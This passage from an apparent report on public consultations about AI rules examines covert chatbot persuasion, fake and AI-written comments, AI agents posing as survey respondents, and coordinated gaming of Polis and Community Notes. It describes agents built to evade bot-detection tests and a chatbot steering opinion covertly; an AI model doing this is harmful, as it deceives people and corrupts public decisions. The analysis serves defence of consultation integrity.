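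Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to keep using it.

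The first of these limits doesn't apply to a deliberation, because everyone is there to talk about the topic, so a smaller experiment within the same study is a better guide. Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or was instructed to give a more favourable one. The more favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for eight weeks of covert argument about basic income and 0.36 for the open conversation. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but the effect of a slanted AI adviser would probably fall between the 1 point and the 21.

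An organiser could also tilt the debate by having a more persuasive model argue one side's case, even if both sides' models had the same instructions and time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

Labelling text as AI-written does not seem to make readers less likely to be persuaded by it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were just as persuasive when labelled as written by AI as when labelled as written by a human expert, although most people believed the labels.

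Checking what the AI says is more promising. Velez and colleagues point out that even covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so an auditor can ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a slant. In a deliberation, the organiser could publish the AI's instructions and every answer it gave. Each side's advisers could also question it before the panel does and attach corrections to answers they think are misleading.

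None of this covers what participants do at home. The constituents in 2006 learned mostly by following the subject in their own time. A panel member who does that today may well ask a chatbot, perhaps one made by the company whose rules the panel is discussing. That person will discuss the topic with it deliberately and at length, which the people in the eight-week experiment hardly ever did.

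## Mass campaigns and fake participants in open consultations

Anyone can respond to an open consultation like California's, and the organiser may see only a name, an email address and some text from each person, whereas the organiser of a panel knows who is on it.

A flood of responses can arise in three ways. In mobilisation, an organisation persuades real people to submit views they hold, often in words the organisation wrote. In impersonation, someone submits responses in the names of real people without their consent. In invention, someone submits responses in the names of people who don't exist.

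### Counting heads and collecting reasons

The harm each of these does depends on how the organiser uses the responses. In some processes, the result depends on how many people are for or against something. In others, the organiser is looking for facts and arguments it had missed, so a good point should carry the same weight whether one person makes it or 10,000 do.

Impersonating people or inventing them makes a head count false, because it adds votes that no real person cast. Mobilising people adds only real votes, so the total is misleading only if the organiser presents it as the view of the public, as could happen with the advocacy group's email described earlier.

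When the organiser is collecting reasons rather than counting votes, it matters much less who sent a comment. For example, a comment might point out that an AI agent that reports crimes will sometimes report a novelist doing research, which is worth knowing whether a novelist, a lobbyist or a computer program sent the comment. But some reasons depend on the sender's own experience. The comment "I am blind, and the chatbot's descriptions leave out what I need" is evidence only if that person exists. Invented people can therefore corrupt this kind of process too, by supplying false experience. Impersonation also wrongs the people whose names it uses, whatever the organiser does with the comments, because it publicly attaches a political opinion to them.

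The volume of comments can also do damage, because software that summarises the most common themes becomes more likely to omit a minority's request. In the earlier example, blind users' request for fuller descriptions of images made up 8% of the comments. Adding 5,000 fake comments about something else would reduce that to 1.3%. The organiser believes it is collecting reasons, but the software is selecting them by how many comments mention them.

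### The net neutrality consultation

The largest known case of fake participation began with a plan for mobilisation and may have involved all three methods. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery to customers. The FCC invited comments and received more than 22 million, a record.

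New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the public comments on repealing net neutrality rules were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press). More than 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million supporting the rules. Investigators never found the source of another 1.6 million in favour of net neutrality, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States.

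Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, ran the industry's campaign and spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Internal documents show that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. They hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that these firms were hired to solicit real comments with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they made up the comments, attached the names and addresses of real consumers from data they had already collected, and claimed that those people had agreed to join the campaign. One firm copied details that had leaked in a data breach. The student used automated software and fake names.

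The industry had paid to mobilise supporters, but contractors impersonated people instead. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. This outcome gives clients of such firms an incentive not to ask how the firms found so many supporters. James recommended that agencies hold advocacy groups and their contractors accountable for comments they submit on other people's behalf, and that lawmakers strengthen the laws against deceptive comments.

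The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017, long before this investigation ended, but it already had good reason to be suspicious. In November, the Pew Research Center (2017) had found that 57% of the comments used duplicate or temporary email addresses, and that many names appeared thousands of times. Senators asked for a delay, but the FCC refused in its final order, available on govinfo. It said it had not relied on comments "devoid of substance", or on near-identical ones that merely expressed support or opposition, and that the law did not require it to verify anyone's identity. In letters to the senators, published by the FCC (2018), Pai added that deciding by tally would require only "calculators performing a simple count". When people complained that someone had used their name, the FCC invited them to file a statement saying so in the public record.

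The FCC's argument is mostly sound. American law treats these consultations as a way to collect reasons, and the fake comments probably didn't cause the repeal. About 9.3 million fake comments opposed the repeal and 8.5 million supported it, so counting them would have pushed the FCC slightly away from repeal.

But the FCC also used the comment volume that it said it had ignored. Pai boasted in his letters of "an unprecedented level of public participation". In the final order, the FCC mentioned the 22 million comments when explaining why it would not add a batch of consumer complaints to the record. One reason was that it thought the complaints very unlikely to reveal a problem that campaigners had overlooked in their "many massive submissions". An agency can therefore refuse to count comments and still use their number to suggest that it has listened.

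An AI company could not easily use the FCC's defence. Anthropic selected principles by how people voted on them, and OpenAI's main result was a rate of agreement. Both counted participants' responses, so fake participants would have changed the results directly.

False comments also reached agencies other than the FCC. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote to people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 5% to 30% of them had not made the comment. GAO could not check most comments at eight of the agencies this way because they had no email address, so the true rate of false comments may be higher or lower.

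### Comments written with AI

Officials can often spot a mass campaign by its repeated text, but AI can now word every letter differently. Even before chatbots, form letters were becoming more sophisticated and harder to identify, as the Technology Policy Institute found when it compared the 2017 consultation with a 2014 one on net neutrality.

A comment written with AI is not necessarily fake. Someone may ask a chatbot to put their own opinion into better English, which is mobilisation at most. Or a campaign may generate a letter and sign it with the name of someone who has never heard of the issue. The two letters could have identical text, so someone has to ask the supposed sender to find out whether a letter is fake.

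The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for much of Southern California, proposed rules to reduce sales of gas heaters. According to Canary Media, the rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise the share of electric heat pumps in their sales to 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. Government Technology reports that more than 20,000 comments arrived through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to run advocacy campaigns. In 2025 the district's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

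The district's staff thought the volume of emails was unusual. According to Planning Magazine, they examined the emails' language and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of those said they had not sent a comment.

Three out of five is very weak evidence. Even if the five were typical, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may well not be, because someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply than someone who sent a comment and forgot about it. The district said it had too few replies to reach a definitive conclusion, and it has not established that AI wrote the comments. Its spokeswoman could not say whether the campaign had influenced the board. Supporters of the rules asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, but neither had opened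 a formal investigation when Canary Media reported the request.

Similar complaints have followed elsewhere. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) covers a dispute over rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes around San Francisco. The group Chevron funded claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. The funding shows that Chevron had an interest in the outcome, but not that any comment was false. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) describes officials in several American communities receiving floods of "seemingly fake" feedback against renewable energy.

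All of these disputes are about energy, perhaps because fossil-fuel companies have a lot of money at stake, or because environmental journalists are the ones investigating. Either way, AI companies have at least as much at stake in the rules for AI, and easier access to the tools.

AI-generated text can also overwhelm an office when every sender is a real person. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals from people whose requests for information have failed. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office now takes appeals only by post or through its website, after receiving AI-generated material that was sometimes wrong or irrelevant. One official warned that some appeals were so long that staff risked missing or misinterpreting the point. The office said it had no evidence of automated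 appeals. Although these are appeals, anyone who reads consultation responses for the reasons they give will face the same difficulty.

### Paid survey panels

AI companies that consult the public have mostly paid survey firms to find participants, rather than inviting comments from everyone. Many of these firms keep large panels of people who answer questionnaires for money. Almost anyone can sign up for some of these panels, so access to a paid survey is less restricted than it appears.

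*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI program that Westwood built to answer surveys as an invented person with a given age, income, education and politics. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents. When Westwood told it to favour one political party, it did so on almost every question but still reported its character's original party, so its profile would not have given it away.

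Westwood then calculated how many such answers it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential election. Between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was leading. Between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small because the race was close. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 32 people, so 33 false answers reverse it. If 70% of 1,000 people prefer one rule for a chatbot and 30% prefer another, reversing the result takes more than 400 false answers. An approval threshold can make the outcome easy to change even when the majority is large. If a principle needs 80% approval from 1,000 people and has 79%, an attacker needs 50 false votes to get it through, while at 81%, 13 false votes are enough to block it. A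 fraudulent election poll also tends to stand out beside other polls, whereas a company will probably run its survey on AI objectives only once.

However, completing a survey is easier than getting into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that platforms such as Prolific track each member's identity, devices and behaviour over time. A program would have to build up a believable history on the platform, and Westwood didn't test whether it could. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. But their main point is sound, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and then be lucky enough to be selected for the survey.

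Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how common AI respondents are. They ran 12 detection tests on 211 people they watched in person, several AI agents, and members of seven survey platforms. Agents passed some of the tests and humans failed others, so the researchers kept the five that humans rarely failed but ordinary commercial agents often failed. They counted anyone who failed at least one of these as possible AI.

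| Source of respondents | Number of people | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| CintTheorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed were probably humans who looked up answers or pasted text, and the samples are small. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. A study that Prolific funded found much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The study used only participants with good records, which would lower the rate, and Westwood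 objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool. The two studies found different rates, but in both MTurk's was far higher than the rest. The choice of supplier therefore matters a great deal, and a report on a public consultation should name it.

Six outside experts who had not seen the detection tests built agents to evade detection, and the tests caught all six. A further agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, evaded detection every time. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such agents are common, because this one cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1.

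That is reassuring about people who answer surveys for money, but not about someone who wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers in Westwood's hardest case would cost about $324, which a company or government could easily afford. The main obstacles are getting the accounts and knowing the tests in advance. Zhang and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to keep changing the tests.

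AI respondents can bias a survey even when nobody intends it. Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On MTurk, removing the flagged responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person sample's average. The higher ratings might come from the software or from the people who use it. Either way, such responses would be especially likely to distort a survey about what AI should do, and some of the answers a company collects about how chatbots should behave could come from chatbots.

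Human participants can also make responses unreliable. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them were necessarily using a chatbot, but the result is a reason for concern for organisers who, like OpenAI, ask people to explain their choices in writing. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that what looks like a bot is often a person in another country trying to earn money, and that people buy and sell MTurk account numbers. A consultation can therefore have fake participants even when humans write the responses, for example if such a person claims to be a retired teacher from Ohio.

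### What each defence costs

Identity checks would stop most invented identities. They would also stop impersonation if they required more than a name and address, since the lead generators had plenty of both. The survey results offer some support for these checks, as Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

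Identity checks greatly reduce privacy, though. The organiser ends up with a list that links names to opinions, and if it leaks, someone could use it to impersonate people in another consultation. An engineer who wants to criticise an employer's AI model may decide not to comment, and so may someone who talked to a chatbot during a mental breakdown. People without the right documents can't take part. A separate body could check identities and tell the organiser only that each respondent is real and has not answered before, but people would have to trust that body. Identity checks also can't show whether a verified person wrote the answer or left it to a chatbot.

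Checking a random sample afterwards is much less intrusive. The Southern California regulator got only five replies, but an organiser could warn commenters at submission that it may contact them. With 400 replies, it could estimate the share of false comments to within about five percentage points, if those who replied were typical. This wouldn't remove the false comments, but it would show whether the total number of comments was meaningful.

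Inviting people by post is stronger protection, because the organiser chooses the addresses and a fake person can't receive an invitation. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit this way are probably immune to invented respondents. An invited person could still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, but that would distort only one response. However, people with important experience can't contribute unless they are invited, and a random sample of 1,000 adults may include very few blind people, or none who use the product.

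Removing duplicate comments is easy and invades nobody's privacy, but when the organiser is counting supporters, it tends to exclude real people and miss sophisticated fakes. Many real supporters of a campaign take part by sending form letters, especially those with little time or little confidence in their writing, while a fraudster can use a chatbot to word every comment differently. When the organiser is collecting reasons, grouping duplicates does no harm as long as the organiser discloses it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) found that some agencies post every copy, others attach the copies to a single comment, and others give only the number, which can create a false picture of who commented. It would be clearer to publish the text once, with the number of copies and the name of the organisation behind it.

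Judging submissions by their reasons instead of counting them requires no proof of identity and should make their number irrelevant, but it favours people who can write like lawyers. Chatbots have reduced that advantage, which is good for access, but they have also increased the amount of text that somebody has to read. The Irish office's web form limits the number of words, and the office's staff worried about people who are not "tech savvy" and about their duties under equality law. The office also charges €50 for each appeal, which presumably discourages mass filing, but a similar fee for a public consultation would exclude poorer people.

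Reading comments for their reasons also gives the organiser more discretion. The organiser can discard unwelcome comments by saying they lack substance, and outsiders will find this harder to detect than a miscount. It could reduce the risk by publishing the comments it set aside and letting an outside reader check a sample of them.

People who have heard all the reasons and agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt or tactful, and then the organiser has to count preferences. It would do best to take reasons from anyone but count only the votes of people it has invited. California plans something similar, with a smaller selected group following its open phase. False testimony from the open phase could still reach the invited group, but the organiser would need to verify only the few personal stories it meant to pass on, rather than the identities of 22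 million people.

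## How a coordinated minority can move a statement-voting result

Inviting people by post keeps out fake participants, but real participants can still coordinate their votes. On a statement-voting platform, a few percent of voters acting together can sometimes influence the result far out of proportion to their numbers. Their influence depends on which statements the software shows people, how it sorts people into groups and how it scores agreement.

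Anthropic's 2023 consultation used a modified version of one such platform, Polis. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 271 Polis consultations, analysed 119 of them closely and examined the platform's source code. The 119 had a median of 332 participants. The largest, for the left-wing German movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000.

### How Polis groups people

A Polis consultation opens with the organiser's seed statements. Participants vote on one statement at a time and can add their own, each up to 140 characters long. Under strict moderation, a new statement appears only after the organiser approves it. Under permissive moderation, it appears immediately, and the organiser can remove it later.

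Polis redraws a map of opinion as votes arrive. Each participant is represented by a row of votes, one for each statement. Most rows have gaps, which Polis fills with the average vote on each statement, according to Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which participants differ most and turns each row into a point on a flat map. A clustering algorithm divides the points into two to five groups, so that points are as close as possible to the centre of their own group. The finished report shows these groups and where they agree and disagree.

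Grossi doubts these steps treat everyone fairly. Filling the gaps gives people opinions they never expressed. The clustering minimises the total distance between people and the centres of their groups, which can leave an unusual person in a group whose typical member thinks quite differently.

The number of groups also depends partly on the order in which votes came in, because Polis starts each redrawing of the groups from the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in only 70 of 112 cases, with more groups in 33 and fewer in nine. Neither count is the correct one, but when an organiser announces that the public has split into two camps, that number may simply result from the order in which people voted.

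Polis is easy to join and does little to check who is voting. By default it recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears the cookie can come back as a new participant. With a few exceptions, people are included in the grouping only if they vote on at least seven statements, which takes about a minute at the usual pace.

### Which statements people see

Participants can't choose which statement comes next. Polis picks it at random, but gives some statements a much better chance than others. Suppose a statement has received *S* votes, of which *A* were agreements and *P* were passes. Its extremity *E* is its distance from the centre of the map, which is large for statements that separate the groups. Then

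*a* = (*A* + 1) / (*S* + 2)

*p* = (*P* + 1) / (*S* + 2)

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

and a statement's chance of coming up next is proportional to its priority.

The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and to 3 after ten. Other things being equal, a statement with no votes is about ten times as likely to come up as one with 20 evenly divided votes.

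The formula also strongly favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, *a* is 11/12 if everyone agreed and 1/12 if everyone disagreed. Squaring the ratio makes the popular statement 121 times as likely to come up if extremity is the same, and 961 times as likely after 30 votes. A statement that the first few voters dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have liked it.

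Passes make a statement even less likely to be shown than disagreements do, because they lower both *a* and 1 − *p*. A statement with five passes is 36 times less likely to come up than one with five disagreements, and 1,296 times less likely than one with five agreements. Five people working together to suppress a rival's statement could log on soon after it appears, wait for the bonus to bring it up, and pass. This would not look suspicious, because people often pass on statements.

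The formula has applied since January 2018, except between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug gave every statement the same chance of being shown, so early votes could not make a statement less likely to appear. Gelauff suggests comparing consultations from before and during the bug as a natural experiment, which could show how much the formula affects results.

### What organisers add and remove

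Organisers of the 119 consultations wrote a median of 23 seed statements, and in 61% of the consultations they added more statements after voting had begun. A majority agreed with 70% of the seed statements, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote.

Organisers rejected about 45% of all the statements participants submitted, though a few large consultations account for much of this. The median consultation rejected 14% of submissions where the list of statements was short enough for most people to finish, and 30% where it was too long. Anthropic's moderators were unusually strict by comparison, removing about three quarters, but they were also preparing text for training a model.

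Nobody tells participants whether the organiser has rejected their statement, so an organiser could easily use rejections to steer the result. However, organisers seem mainly to have removed statements that people found confusing or beside the point. Among statements that had received at least ten votes before the organiser removed them, agreement was 9 percentage points lower than for similar statements that stayed, and most of the difference came from extra passes rather than extra disagreement. This comparison doesn't cover statements that organisers rejected before anyone could vote on them.

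### A score that multiplies

Anthropic ranked statements by group-aware consensus. Participedia's *Polis* calls this "group-informed consensus" and describes it as the platform's core metric. To calculate it, the software estimates the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together.

Suppose a consultation on AI has two groups, one of 600 people and one of 400, and 90% of each agree that a chatbot should correct users who get a fact wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.81. Then 100 people join together, all intending to vote against the statement. Their effect on the score depends on whether the software puts them in one of the existing groups or in a third group with a few ordinary voters, where 5% agree.

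| Where the 100 dissenters end up | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus | Agreement in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never joined | 90% | 0.81 | 90% |
| In the larger group | 82% | 0.69 | 77% |
| In the smaller group | 82% | 0.65 | 72% |
| In a third group | 82% | 0.04 | 5% |

The lowest score that got a statement into Anthropic's public constitution was 0.723, so any of the three outcomes could have kept this statement out. In the last case, 9% of participants, or about 30 people in a consultation of median size, have in effect vetoed a statement that 82% support.

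The coalition can also use its veto to choose between statements. Suppose 70% of each original group supports another statement, that a chatbot should never contradict a user unless asked. If 95% of the third group supports it too, it scores 0.47 and ranks far above the statement about correcting errors. The coalition can't push through a statement that most other people reject, since the score can't exceed 0.2 if only 20% of one original group agrees. But among statements that the others find acceptable, the coalition has a large influence on which rank highest.

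Group-aware consensus is supposed to give minorities this power. Suppose the 100 newcomers are blind and vote against a statement that chatbots should describe images in no more than five words. A simple majority would ignore them, but group-aware consensus stops the other 1,000 participants from imposing the limit on them. The arithmetic is the same as in a coordinated campaign, and the votes on that statement don't show which of the two is happening.

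The protection may even work better for a coalition than for a real minority. Members of a coalition can copy one another's votes on every statement, which makes them easy for a clustering algorithm to pick out. Blind users, for example, agree about image descriptions but disagree about privacy, politics and jokes, so the algorithm would probably scatter them among the other groups. In any case, Polis reported only two groups in 85 of the 114 consultations for which Gelauff had a figure.

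The number of groups also affects the scores. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups, 0.73 if there are three and 0.66 if there are four. This doesn't matter to an organiser who takes the top 75 statements, because only rank counts and the extra group lowers all such scores alike. But if the organiser accepts everything above 0.7, a recalculation that finds four groups instead of two can remove a statement even though nobody has changed their vote.

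### Voting on everything

The example assumed that everyone votes on the statement, which is realistic only when the list is short. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements available to them in the consultations where most people could finish the list, and on 15% in the others.

A coalition can gain a lot of influence by voting on more statements than other participants do. Suppose the 1,000 ordinary participants each vote on a random 15% of the statements, while the 100 dissenters vote on all of them. The statement about correcting errors then gets about 150 votes from ordinary participants and 100 from dissenters, so 9% of the participants cast 40% of the votes. Overall agreement falls to 54%. Even if the software puts the dissenters in the smaller group, so that they have no veto, the score falls to 0.30. The longer consultations had a median of 208 statements, which a determined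 person could vote on in about half an hour.

Organisers can largely remove this advantage by keeping the list of statements short. But they then have to reject or combine more of the public's submissions, which gives them more power over the result. They could instead count only a random sample of each person's votes, so that someone who answers 200 statements has no more influence than someone who answers 30.

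Gelauff excluded two of the 271 consultations because of concerns about the integrity of the votes, but doesn't say what happened in them. They may or may not have been cases of brigading, in which an organised group joins an open process to swing its result.

### Taking the lowest group, or fixing the groups

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least (last column of the table), which also rewards agreement between groups. Unlike with multiplication, a statement with 90% support in every group scores 90% whether there are two groups or five. But a coalition that forms its own group has as strong a veto as it does with multiplication.

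The same work also proposes a more flexible rule that allows something in between. If *a* is a group's level of agreement, *b* is the level in the least favourable group and *s* is the group's share of participants, the group gets a weight of

e^(α(*b* − *a*)) × *s*^β.

When α is 0 and β is 1, each group counts according to its size, so the score is overall agreement. As α grows, the least favourable group counts for more, and when α is very large and β is 0, only that group counts. With α at 2 and β at 1, the statement that the third group tried to veto gets a weighted average score of 0.60, between the overall agreement of 0.82 and the lowest group's 0.05. The organiser can therefore weaken the coalition's veto, but only by weakening the blind users' veto equally.

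*Democratic Policy Development* also prevents coalitions from creating their own group, because it defines groups by demographic traits rather than by how people vote. If the groups are age bands, 100 dissenters of various ages can only lower agreement a little in each. They could have a larger effect on one group by lying about their age. Suppose 50 participants are over 80, and 45 of them support the statement. If all 100 dissenters claim to be over 80 too, agreement in that group falls from 90% to 30%. As in a lottery with quotas, small groups are the most tempting to claim, so the organiser should verify the trait or use only large groups. Fixed groups can also miss the division that matters, since people's views on chatbots may have little to do with their age.

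### Evidence from Community Notes

Most research on attacking rules of this kind concerns Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X publishes a note if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The stakes differ from those of a consultation on AI, but X has released its algorithm and data, so researchers can test attacks on a large working system.

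The core of the algorithm treats each rating as the sum of four parts: the average rating, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It attributes approval of a note to viewpoint if only one political side likes the note, and to helpfulness if both sides do. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

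Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some of the raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes that leaned one way politically. When these attackers made up about 20% of raters, they blocked every helpful note they targeted, without affecting notes that leaned the other way. When ordinary raters were polarised, or rated mainly notes from one side, as few as 5% could block nine in ten of the targeted notes. X's code removes raters who are often out of step with the final decisions, but this filter failed once there were enough attackers to change those decisions.

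The simulated attackers never made a mistake or lost interest. Even without them, the algorithm performed poorly, failing to publish 30–40% of helpful notes under favourable conditions. The simulation also left out X's defences against coordinated attacks. The percentages are therefore rough, but it is worrying that the damage was so one-sided. A consultation that lost only the principles one faction disliked could still seem to be working, because many other principles would be approved.

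Attackers may also be able to promote bad notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) calculated from X's past ratings that attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The attackers create a false impression of consensus by voting as if they came from different camps. Sometimes they can even raise a note's score by rating it "Not Helpful". The calculation covers only the core algorithm, and the researchers have since added protections to the live system.

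An attacker can also lower a score while appearing supportive. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that X's formula in effect starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. Suppose a note has 20 ratings, each 0.6 higher than the rater's generosity and viewpoint would predict. Its helpfulness is 20 × 0.6 / 29, or 0.41, so it qualifies. Two more people then rate it 0.1 higher than predicted. If the other estimates stay the same, helpfulness falls to 0.39 and the note no longer qualifies. This can't happen in Polis as long as the groups stay the same, because another agreement never lowers a group's level of agreement.

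Laprevotte proposes adding a rule that would publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on every measure, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. This would make it harder to block notes but easier to promote them. In tests, one established account could block 24.4% of targeted notes under X's current system and 5.6% with the new rule. But five accounts working together could promote 4.0% of their targets under the current system and 17.7% with the new rule.

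Polis is similarly lopsided, because blocking a statement is much easier than promoting one. Suppose 60% of both original groups support a statement, which gives it a score of 0.36. To promote it, half of the 100 newcomers vote like the larger group on every other statement, and half vote like the smaller one. If all 100 support the statement, its score rises only to 0.41. The same number of people acting as a separate group could have cut a score of 0.81 to 0.04. For a list of AI principles, this imbalance may be preferable, since a bad principle could do more harm in a model than the absence of a good one. But a company has an interest in seeing statements blocked if its existing rules apply wherever the public reaches no agreement.

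Meta has adopted a similar system and plans to extend it beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends initially leaving out countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks. It also warns that a single scale of disagreement can miss divisions over religion, language or caste, so two majority groups might agree on a note that harms a minority. The Board did not have the data to analyse how Meta's system had performed, so its conclusions are judgements about risk.

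### Flooding the list

A coalition can also fill the list with its own material without changing the scoring. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) simulates this on a different kind of system, which ranks arguments and shows each voter up to 20 for each side before they vote. An argument rises in the ranking when voters endorse it or when it links to other arguments they have endorsed. One simulated poll asked 1,000 voters whether society should respond to AI by guaranteeing everyone housing, food and emergency healthcare, with 30 possible reasons on each side. Syed and colleagues measured coverage, the share of each side's reasons that appeared in the average voter's list.

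Coalitions made up between 5% and 25% of voters. Their members were real people with one vote each, so they controlled only what they wrote, linked to and endorsed. In one attack, they wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to the most popular argument on their side. This made no detectable difference to coverage at any coalition size. The attack may have drawn more attention to their arguments, but it only replaced one ordinary argument with another.

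In another attack, every member wrote arguments that repeated the same two reasons and linked them to the two most popular arguments. This did enormous damage. A simple defence, which gave less weight to links that few people had made, reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

| Coalition's share of voters | Coverage without the defence | Coverage with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
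| 5% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall to 0.34 without the defence and to 0.44 with it, but these figures seem to come from coalitions of different sizes. For a coalition of 15%, the fair comparison is 0.34 without the defence and 0.52 with it.

Repetition caused about four fifths of the damage. When a coalition of 25% wrote just as much but varied its reasons, coverage with the defence fell only to 0.75. The coalition also couldn't beat the defence by having several members make the same links. When members worked in groups of 50, each link carried more weight, but the coalition produced only ten arguments instead of 250, and coverage recovered to 0.76.

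The effect varied more between voters than the averages show. With the defence and a coalition of 15%, 58% of voters saw fewer than half of the reasons for at least one side. When the coalition was large, choosing arguments at random gave better coverage than the defended ranking, because random choice ignores endorsements and links. But the defended ranking put more distinct reasons in the first few places, which matters if people stop reading early.

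Syed and colleagues stress that their voters are simulated and never get bored or change their minds, so a real coalition could do better or worse. Still, Polis's bonus for new statements should make flooding easier. Suppose a consultation has 180 statements with 20 evenly divided votes each, and a coalition submits 20 versions of one complaint. If all 200 statements have the same extremity, the next statement a participant sees has a 52% chance of being one of the coalition's. The advantage fades as the copies collect votes, but by then some participants will have left.

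Moderators can prevent this by removing duplicates, as Anthropic's did, but permissive moderation lets the copies through. The platform could instead group similar statements automatically and give each cluster a single bonus. Someone would have to check the clusters, because two statements can differ by one word and mean opposite things.

### Giving minorities a share

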